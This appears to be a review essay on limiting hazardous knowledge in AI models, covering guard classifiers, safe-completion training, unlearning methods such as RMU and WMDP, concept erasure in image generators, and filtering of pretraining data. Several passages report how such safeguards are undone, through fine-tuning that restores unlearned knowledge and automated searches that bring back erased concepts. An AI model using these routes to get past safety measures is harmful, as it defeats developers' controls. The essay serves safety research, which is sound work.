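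Kang and colleagues find that guards in general do the opposite, missing harm more often than they raise false alarms. On social media content, the guards averaged 0.701 precision and 0.479 recall. The test set has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so a guard with those scores would miss 52% of the harmful ones and flag about 20% of the harmless ones. A false-alarm rate of 20% is still high, although the harmless examples were deliberately similar to harmful ones.

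### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these guards still have to decide whether a request is acceptable, and sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to tell. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. A finer category for fireworks would not have helped, since both questions would fall under it.

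The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained models to control what goes into the answer instead. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on crime, a model refused any request that looked like one for instructions. Under the new policy, it can give general information as long as the answer would not make a crime materially easier. It may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, for example, but may not give a working procedure. In training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited but safe one, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Each answer then earns a reward:

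r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical example, a detailed answer to a risky chemistry question might score h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for the same reward. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it over both. Explaining risks and suggesting safer alternatives count as helpful, so a good refusal can also earn a fair reward.

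Yuan and colleagues' comparison was properly controlled, unlike most comparisons between guards. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was more helpful. It was also safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about crime. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30%, with the rest tied.

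Biology was the hardest case, because most dangerous questions there could also come from a legitimate researcher. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which it had trained on safe completions. Among answers that broke the policy, 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so the training method can't account for the whole difference.

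Safe completions make a badly drawn category less damaging, since a harmless user whose request is wrongly classed as harmful may still get a useful answer. Every safety-related prompt in training still belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and the category determines which policy text the graders apply. Intent also matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to somebody else.

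## What unlearning removes beyond its target and what it leaves behind

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas guard models and trained refusals leave it there and are meant to control who gets it. If unlearning works, developers no longer have to guess what a user intends. But they must first decide which knowledge counts as dangerous, and a neural network has no list of facts to delete it from.

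### Turning "hazardous biology" into sets of text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions have to be a proxy because a public test about real weapons would help people build them.

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. The highest is instructions for weapons, which they left out of the test. The test questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology, and cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the highest level. Li and colleagues expect that a model without the middle level will also lack much of the highest.

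The biology forget set consists of the research papers that the team used to write the biology questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for keywords, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those rated 9 or higher.

Li and colleagues first collected retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary programming text, on the same subjects as the forget sets. But their method worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common, because the model relearned the unwanted material when the two were similar. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, as the retain set. They checked what the model kept with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects.

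In practice, unlearning researchers now define "hazardous biology" by a set of papers to forget, a set of encyclopedia articles to retain, and two tests, WMDP and MMLU. They still use the same materials. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP texts as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set, and reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than the 2024 method.

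### What the 2024 method removed

Li and colleagues' method, RMU, trains the model to minimise the sum of two losses:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M(t) is the model's activation for token t at one chosen layer, before or after the change. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how large the scrambled activations become, and α sets how strongly training keeps the model's activations on the retain text close to their original values. RMU changes the weights of only the chosen layer and the two before it.

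These formulas contain no term for danger, so only the choice of texts determines what the method removes. An earlier version pushed the activations towards a direction that was supposed to represent a novice's understanding. The removal turned out to come from making the activations larger, and a random direction worked just as well.

Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so a fair measure of damage is the share of its lead over guessing that a model loses. Zephyr-7B, for example, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on hazardous biology, losing 84% of its lead. The table gives the same calculation for three open models.

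| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (target) | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Virology, from MMLU | 97% | All | 63% |
| College biology, from MMLU | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (target) | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Computer security, from MMLU | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| College computer science, from MMLU | 4% | 16% | None |
| Hazardous chemistry (not a target) | None | 10% | 2% |

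Most of this does not show up in averages over the whole exam. Zephyr's total MMLU score fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, while it lost nearly all its knowledge of introductory virology. It lost a larger share of that harmless knowledge than of the hazardous biology RMU was supposed to remove. College biology, which is further from the target, was almost unaffected. RMU therefore removed something closer to knowledge of viruses than to knowledge of either biology or bioweapons, which makes sense if viruses are what most of the forget papers have in common.

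The chemistry row is the most informative for the question of natural units. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage. If these models stored knowledge about weapons of mass destruction as one unit, removing the biological part should also have lowered the chemistry score, but that score barely changed.

Within biology, the effect of unlearning extended beyond the public test questions. The team had withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on them after unlearning was close to its accuracy on the public ones. If the knowledge forms a natural unit, intervening on part of it should affect the rest in this way. But if *hazardous* biology were a natural unit, unlearning should also have spared introductory virology, and instead it affected the whole topic, including the harmless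 parts.

That conclusion depends on RMU being selective. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried SSD, an older method. It lowered Zephyr's chemistry score from 45.8% to 33.8% without targeting chemistry, but it also lowered the total MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%, so the drop in chemistry is not evidence of a shared unit.

In all three models, unlearning reduced performance on the harmless neighbouring subject more in biology (introductory virology) than in cybersecurity (computer security). Li and colleagues had expected biology to be easier to separate. Some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use to defenders, whereas attackers and defenders of computer networks need mostly the same skills. The comparison is loose, since nobody has measured whether introductory virology is as close to its target as computer security is, but the forget set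 may not contain a separation that is clear to an expert.

### When a loss counts as damage

The same team also unlearned three ordinary subjects from Zephyr, using textbooks as the forget sets, and tested a neighbouring subject each time.

| Subject unlearned | Lead over guessing lost | Neighbour | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 91% | Jurisprudence | 74% |
| Economics | 93% | Econometrics | 21% |
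| Physics | 86% | Mathematics | 56% |

The figure for mathematics is shaky, because the model scored only 34.6% before unlearning and a drop of about five points erased more than half its lead. The contrast between the other two rows is clearer. By name, jurisprudence is part of law and econometrics is part of economics, so a taxonomy would treat the two pairs alike, but the model lost most of its jurisprudence and kept most of its econometrics. A likely reason is that books on legal theory read like other law books, while econometrics takes much of its vocabulary from statistics.

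Li and colleagues count the loss of jurisprudence as a failure of precision, but somebody who wanted to remove "law" could call it a success, since jurisprudence is part of law. Whether unlearning has gone too far depends on where people drew the target's boundary before the experiment. The same is true of virology, since a company that had decided no public chatbot should teach the subject at all would find little wrong with Zephyr's results.

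### What stays in the model

A low test score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. RMU alters three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations to look for traces of the knowledge, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

In a second test, however, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score on hazardous cybersecurity. This is only limited evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, because the training could have taught it the material again. It does show that RMU offers little protection once other people can train the model, which is one reason some developers prefer to remove hazardous text before training.

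How much survives also varies from fact to fact. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether well-connected facts are harder to forget. They unlearned two subjects, the Harry Potter books and the US senators of 2000 to 2010, from four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject they drew a graph that links two names if the source text mentions them together. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 names and 35,922 links. A question's score is

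score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

where the sum runs over the names in the question, freq(n) is how often a name occurs in it, and hops(n) is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry once and someone two links away once scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then used two unlearning methods. The first retrains the model to continue the forget text with something generic, and it weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second directly lowers the probability of the forget text while penalising changes elsewhere. It turned the correlation negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models became more likely to lose better-connected facts.

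These correlations are modest, since even one of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. The score also reflects the question more than the fact, because a question that names more characters gives the model more clues. Still, the change of sign is consistent enough to show that connected knowledge does not always resist removal. Two developers with the same forget set can leave different knowledge in their models because they chose different methods.

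### Why neighbours go too

Researchers usually explain damage to neighbouring subjects by entanglement, meaning that the model uses the same internal structure for them and for the target. A simple weight update shows how this could work. A layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W. The update adds v·hᵀ to W, where h is the activation for a harmful question and v is the change the developer wants to cause. The output for any activation x then changes by v times the dot product h·x.

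In an invented example with two numbers per activation, let h = (3, 1) be the activation for the harmful question and b = (2, 0) the activation for a harmless question on the same topic. The update changes the output for the harmful question by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 times v, and the output for the harmless one by 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 times v. An unrelated question with activation (−1, 3) has a dot product of zero with h, so its output does not change. The damage to other questions depends on how much their activations overlap with h, regardless of how a taxonomy classifies them.

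Earlier studies did not test this explanation directly. They compared different data or unlearning methods on one model, so the overlap inside the model was never the only difference. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and methods the same and changed the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. In every layer of each model, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

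In the final phase of training, biology articles could change only the reserved part of the model. That part was switched off for a tenth of the other articles so that the model learned to work without it. The six models differed in how long this phase lasted, from none of the training to all of it. On three measures, longer phases moved the activations for biology further from those for other subjects, with the largest increase between phases of 40% and 60% of training.

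Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Under two methods, one of them RMU, the damage was about a quarter as large in the best-separated models as in the ordinary model. Under the third, it was about three quarters as large, and the error ranges overlapped.

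Wybitul and colleagues point out that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. RMU also did very little damage in every model, about a hundredth as much as the method that responded least, so a fourfold reduction in RMU's damage is small in absolute terms. For subjects next to biology (medicine, chemistry and earth science), one method again did about four times less damage in the separated models, but RMU's damage showed no clear order.

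All six models were trained on the same encyclopedia, and biology is just as closely related to medicine whichever model is used. Yet how cleanly biology could be removed depended on how the developers had trained the model. Damage to neighbouring subjects therefore depends partly on the particular network, which makes it a poor guide to where the divisions in a subject lie. The experiment also can't show that "biology" is a natural unit, because the topic labels came from Wikipedia's automatic classifier, and the researchers could presumably have reserved part of the network for any other set of labelled articles.

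### Protecting the harmless side

If overlap causes the damage, a developer can block changes along the directions the model uses for harmless questions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) does this with pairs of harmless and harmful questions on the same subject, such as checking a software patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes. The method records the model's activations on the harmless questions, finds the few directions that account for 95% of their size, and removes those directions from every update.

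In the example above, protecting b means removing the first coordinate from h, which leaves (0, 1). The update then has no effect on the harmless question, but its effect on the harmful one drops from 10v to v. A developer could make up for this by multiplying the update by ten, but harmless questions outside the protected set could then be affected more than before. For example, one at (1, 1) would change by 10v instead of the original 4v.

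Real models have far more room for unlearning. In the layers that Ronchetti edits, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average across four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, leaving 92% free. With a stricter threshold of 99% and larger sets of harmless questions, between 27% and 73% remained free.

The results vary a lot between models. On the paired questions, harmful compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in Qwen3.5-4B but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in Gemma-3-4B, and both models still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly. A second version, which edits the weights in one step without training, lowered Gemma's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1% and Granite's from 38.4% to 31.5%. By the measure used earlier, Gemma lost 12% of its lead over guessing and Granite lost about half. RMU removed around 80% of that lead in older models,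 along with much of their knowledge of computer security.

Both protected versions also resisted recovery for all 100 steps of further training that Ronchetti tested, while a version without the protection regained half of what it had lost within 30 steps.

According to Ronchetti, standard methods struggle to suppress harmful answers without damaging closely related expertise on all three recent benchmarks with overlapping forget and retain material (ConceptGuard, BLUR and PreUnlearn). Ronchetti's own paired questions come from ConceptGuard. Such pairs are a stricter test than MMLU because each harmless question is closely related to a harmful one. They also fix the boundary between harmful and harmless in advance, since the method protects whatever the question writers classed as harmless.

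### Erasing broad and narrow concepts from image models

Harmful knowledge has no agreed hierarchy, so it is hard to say how far removing one concept damages broader or narrower ones. Everyday objects are easier to study because they do have a hierarchy (a red car is a car, and a car is a vehicle) and anyone can see whether a picture contains one. Several groups have therefore studied removal in image generators, where it is usually called concept erasure.

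*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE, built from 79 objects in 11 broad classes. Each prompt names an object and can specify its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The researchers applied six erasure methods to the open image generator Stable Diffusion, generated four images per prompt, and used other models to check what the images showed.

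Erasing a whole class by name mostly failed to remove its members. The table shows how often prompts for members of a class, such as "car" or "red car", still produced something from that class.

| Class erased | Before erasure | After, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
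| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

A model that would no longer draw "a vehicle" still drew bicycles. In six of the 11 classes, the success rate stayed above 87% under every method.

Unlearning removed narrower targets more thoroughly, but it also removed things outside the target. Averaged over the benchmark, the success rate fell from 93% to between 23% and 34% for prompts that should have stopped working, and from 92% to between 53% and 67% for prompts that should have been unaffected. When used to erase "blue couch", all six methods also removed the model's ability to draw a blue chair.

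Saha and colleagues measured the distance between two prompts by the similarity of their text embeddings and by the number of attributes that have to change to turn one into the other. By both measures, the methods were least effective at removing the prompts furthest from the target among those that should have been removed, and did the most damage to the nearest prompts among those that should have been kept. For example, "red car" is far from "vehicle" even though a red car is a vehicle, and "blue chair" is close to "blue couch" even though a chair is not a couch. What the methods removed depended on closeness to the target phrase and did not follow the boundaries in the hierarchy.

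Some damage didn't depend on a concept's distance from the target. When a prompt combined an erased object with an ordinary one, the erased object's colour or material often appeared on the other object. For example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench with a bird could produce a wooden bird. Such transfers happened in 35% of cases before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

### Keeping neighbours against removing the target

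In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) examined how five erasure methods affect different kinds of neighbouring concepts, using more than 100 concepts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers look-alikes such as cat and tiger, artists with similar styles, members of the same group such as goldfish and guppy, and things that people mention together, such as sun and moon.

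Erasure did the most damage to similar artists, which the original model drew recognisably 69% of the time and the erased models 23% to 61% of the time. For look-alike objects, the rate fell from 85% to between 64% and 83%. UCE preserved look-alikes best but was the worst at removing the target, which still appeared in 42% of its images. With Receler, the target appeared in only 8% of images, but look-alikes were recognisable only 65% of the time.

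Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off between erasing a concept thoroughly and preserving unrelated ones in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. After the gentlest of seven erasure methods, the model still drew unrelated concepts correctly 75% of the time, but an automated search for inputs that would bring back the erased concept succeeded in 71% of images. After the harshest, the search succeeded in under 1% of images, but the model drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52% of the time.

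A natural way to protect neighbouring concepts is to include them in the retain set. Amara and colleagues tried this by erasing "cat" with the tiger, the panther and other similar animals in the retain set. Quality improved for these animals but did not return to its original level. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, did not help them. But the cat became more likely to reappear with each similar animal added to the retain set.

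Li and colleagues had the same problem with language models when the model relearned the unwanted material from their biology retain set. The same result in two very different kinds of model suggests a general limit. A retain set can mark the boundary between what to keep and what to remove only if it contains examples close to that boundary, and those examples contain much of what the developer wants to remove.

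### Erasing by list or by group

Erasing "vehicle" leaves cars, so a developer could instead erase every type of vehicle. Saha and colleagues tested a small version of this idea by erasing 63 variants of "couch", such as "red couch" and "large couch", either all at once or one after another. Erasing them one after another removed the couch more effectively, while models that had them erased all at once continued to draw couches. The variants differ only in size, colour and material, so the experiment doesn't show that erasing cars, buses and trucks in turn would remove vehicles. A lower score for the target also doesn't measure how 63 rounds of erasure affected related concepts such as armchairs.

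Other experiments suggest that erasing a long list of concepts damages a model's ability to draw what it should keep. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) erased growing numbers of objects and celebrities and checked how well the model still drew 100 objects it was supposed to keep. They compared their own method, SuPLoRA, with MACE, an existing method that trains a separate module for each concept.

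| Concepts erased | Objects still drawn correctly, MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 93% | 93% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81% | 87% |
| 20 objects | 80% | 83% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59% | 74% |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual concepts | 51% | 65% |

With MACE, adding ten celebrities to the list harmed the remaining objects almost as much as adding ten more objects. Celebrities are not close in meaning to goldfish or golf balls, so part of the damage must come from the number of erasures, and that part affects everything. A list of very narrow concepts would be long, so it would do damage even if each concept could be erased cleanly on its own.

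SuPLoRA groups related concepts and erases each group with one shared module. Software clusters the concepts by similarity, then a language model names a parent for each cluster, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. The method keeps its changes away from the directions that represent the parent, so that the model can still draw a bird after macaws are erased. Ronchetti's method does much the same for harmless questions.

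Tu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each one did. Without the grouping, the size of the trained modules rose from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes, but accuracy on the concepts to keep barely fell, from 72.9% to 72.5%. When they also removed the protection for the parent, accuracy fell to 67.8%. It fell further, to 60.5%, when they stopped training the model to draw the rest of each picture as usual. The grouping therefore mainly saved storage, and the other two parts were almost entirely responsible for preserving other concepts.

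Amara and colleagues found that erasing related concepts together left neighbouring concepts with fewer visual defects. The neighbours scored 78.3, where higher is better, compared with 71.4 after erasing unrelated concepts together and 71.9 after erasing one concept alone. The related groups consisted of a concept and its paraphrases, such as "cat" and "kitten", so the gain may come more from covering one concept fully than from finding the right level of a hierarchy.

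The parent categories in Tu and colleagues' hierarchy differ in how general they are. The giant panda and the killer whale have the parent "mammal", while the dalmatian has "dog" and the Persian cat has "cat". For celebrities, the team also tried splitting "person" by gender, occupation and skin colour, and the model's pictures of the parent categories improved slightly with each added split. These results don't point to one correct set of parents.

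### Whether the image results carry over to language models

Three patterns appear in both kinds of model. Unlearning does the most damage close to its target, retain examples near the boundary weaken the removal, and keeping updates away from protected directions limits the damage. The failure to remove the members of a broad class is less likely to appear in both, because of how developers specify the target.

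Image erasers usually start from a name, whereas language-model unlearning starts from documents. Erasing "vehicle" from an image model breaks the link between that word and pictures of vehicles, but the word "car" has its own link, which remains. A forget set on vehicles would be full of cars, buses and bicycles, so unlearning would target them directly. Li and colleagues' results support this, since the model lost the ability to answer their withheld questions as well as the public ones. The image methods tend to remove too little of a broad target, while RMU removed the target and the harmless material around it.

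If that is right, splitting "toxins" into ricin, abrin and the rest would do little to stop individual toxins from escaping unlearning in a language model, because papers on toxins already mention them. The split could instead help a developer choose a forget set that contains less harmless toxicology. But a narrow forget set on ricin would still share most of its vocabulary with medical papers on ricin poisoning, just as "blue couch" shares a word with "blue chair".

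The image studies also provide little evidence about harm. Saha and colleagues worked with furniture and animals. Tu and colleagues did erase four sexual concepts, the only harmful items in their benchmark, but they used an empty prompt in place of a parent category, so these concepts have no hierarchy. An object is a couch regardless of how people use it, whereas hazardous virology differs from harmless virology largely in what people use it for.

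A direct test on language models would copy the design of SEE. Researchers would take a subject with known levels, unlearn it at each level using the same amount of text, and then test the levels above and below as well as neighbouring concepts at the same level. If unlearning ricin also removed abrin but left knowledge of how to treat poisoning intact, that would be some evidence that "plant toxins" is a unit in that model. Wybitul and colleagues' results suggest repeating the test on models with different training, because a division that appears in only one model may result from its training.

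## Filtering training data by document or by token

A developer who filters training data, instead of using unlearning after training, has to choose how much text to remove around each dangerous passage. Rathi and Radford always filtered out medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but varied the size of the pieces they removed, from whole documents to single tokens.

### Two ways to filter a token

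A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token that counts towards the loss. A document filter discards any document that a classifier scores above a threshold, so none of its tokens count. A token filter keeps the document and leaves out only the tokens that the classifier marks.

Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter. Suppose the classifier marks the last three words of "After lunch the nurse will insert the catheter". Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict those words, but they stay in its input, so it can use them to predict the next sentence. Removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the words. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from its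 input.

The case for filtering by token is that medical text is scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford's classifiers flagged at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in their training data, but classified only 18% of the documents as medical overall. A document filter therefore leaves some medical text in at least 59% of the original documents. It also removes a lot of non-medical text, since only about half the tokens in the medical documents were medical. Models can learn from scattered text, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages.

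### What a compute slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, filtering out medical content while trying to keep the neighbouring subject of biology. For the 521-million-parameter models, they varied the classifier thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token and document filtering led to the same loss on medical papers, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology papers, so it did less damage to the models' performance on biology.

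To compare models of different sizes, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medicine

Among the largest models, those trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as ordinary models trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, the fraction was less than 1/7,000.

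Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not make the model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05 (an invented but plausible exponent), a slowdown of 30 would raise loss by 19%, and a slowdown of 7,000 would raise it by 56%. The 7,000 figure also seems to rely on extrapolation. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the smallest unfiltered model used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest, well above 1/7,000.

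The models' answers to medical questions show the difference more directly. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave the wrong bacteria, *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, but did describe food poisoning. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on less closely related subjects.

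Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they filtered out specialised code and text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

### Where "medical" ends

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used as tests. It includes virology, immunology, human physiology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry. A hospital would be unlikely to divide medicine this way, and a university might put virology under biology. The definition works for testing whether a filter removes its target, but they did not derive it from the training text.

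Filtering smaller pieces of text still requires a definition of what to remove. For example, an article might contain the sentence "The virus enters lung cells through a receptor that helps control blood pressure." A document filter classifies the whole article at once. A token filter has to classify the word "receptor" as part of virology and physiology, which count as medicine, or of biochemistry, which may not. Token filtering can separate a paragraph about *Salmonella* from the recipe around it, but it can't split a single word that is used in both medicine and biochemistry.

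Even the length of the marked phrases depended on settings, which Rathi and Radford chose mostly by inspection. To label the classifier's training data, they used the 600 medical latents they had selected from a sparse autoencoder. They marked a token as medical if its activation on at least two of those latents was four standard deviations above average, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with any activation on at least one of them, so that it would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Stricter settings would have produced shorter phrases.

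Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text around it. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, although the gap grew with model size. The classifier can presumably learn from many documents that "catheter" appears mainly in medical ones while "lunch" appears in all kinds. A developer could therefore filter by token without labeling individual tokens.

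### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To measure the effect of errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. Flipping 10% of them raises the error rate to about 19%, since 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.81 of the decisions remain correct. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

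A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch more medical text, though the filter will then remove more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford found that this can still work if the model is large enough to learn the other subjects from what remains. But the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything, so setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between coverage and over-blocking as it does for a guard model.

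Missing labels also make filtering much less effective. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half their training data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

A disagreement about definitions could be worse than random mistakes. Random mistakes let through some text on every medical topic, but a developer who counts virology as biology rather than medicine lets through all text on virology. The model can then learn virology in full, even if the classifier applies the developer's definition perfectly.

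### One category for everything unfamiliar

Filtering also affects how well a developer can later teach a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates.

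Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. In a test on small models, probes on the token-filtered models could still separate medical from non-medical documents, but they were much worse than probes on an unfiltered model at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filter that removes very small pieces of text can therefore leave a model with a coarser division of the subject. That division is enough for refusing all medical questions, but it would make it harder to respond differently to different medical topics.

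### A second comparison of the two filters

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It mainly tests a different method, which trains the model against medical documents during pretraining, but it includes both kinds of filter for comparison. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model.

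| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage to medicine as document filtering, but also about twice as much to biology. The ratio of damage in medicine to damage in biology was nearly the same for both filters at every model size. In the largest models, it was 2.9 with document filtering and 3.0 with token filtering.

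These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to do equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to damage medicine as much as the token filter did might have done more harm to biology. But the results show that switching to tokens doesn't protect a neighbouring subject unless the developer considers that subject when setting the threshold.

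Glarou and Jaggi also found a smaller advantage in durability for token removal. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that their largest token-removal model needed almost nine times as much fine-tuning as the document-filtered one to regain its medical ability. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest models the ratio was 2.2, and both amounts were tiny. The token-removal model needed 230,000 tokens of medical papers and the document-filtered one needed 100,000.

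With Glarou and Jaggi's method, training against only the medical tokens in a document, rather than the whole document, did somewhat less damage to the model's knowledge of biology but made medicine easier to relearn. They suggest that errors in the token labels may partly explain the easier relearning.

### Filtering hazardous biology

Medicine is only a stand-in for harmful knowledge, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons, a subject much closer to the real concern. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, which Li and colleagues had built for unlearning. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training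 data. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept about half of them.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated knowledge. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related papers, whereas 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues used much larger models and tested answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical papers.

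The filtered models could answer questions about a relevant passage when the researchers put it in the prompt. The filter had kept particular facts out of the training data, but the models could still understand and use those facts when given them.

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to define the line between acceptable and unacceptable biology, and used WMDP's line instead. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier in their filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering by token might save some of the harmless text, but none of these studies tried it on hazardous biology.

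### Widening the category instead

Shilov and colleagues varied the category being filtered, using a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, while a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The stricter filter left the model with less knowledge of biology, presumably because articles on those subjects contain some biology. But it gave a worse trade-off between removing biology and keeping the neighbouring subjects, and it increased the fine-tuning needed to restore biology knowledge by only about 8%, from 85 million to 92 million tokens.

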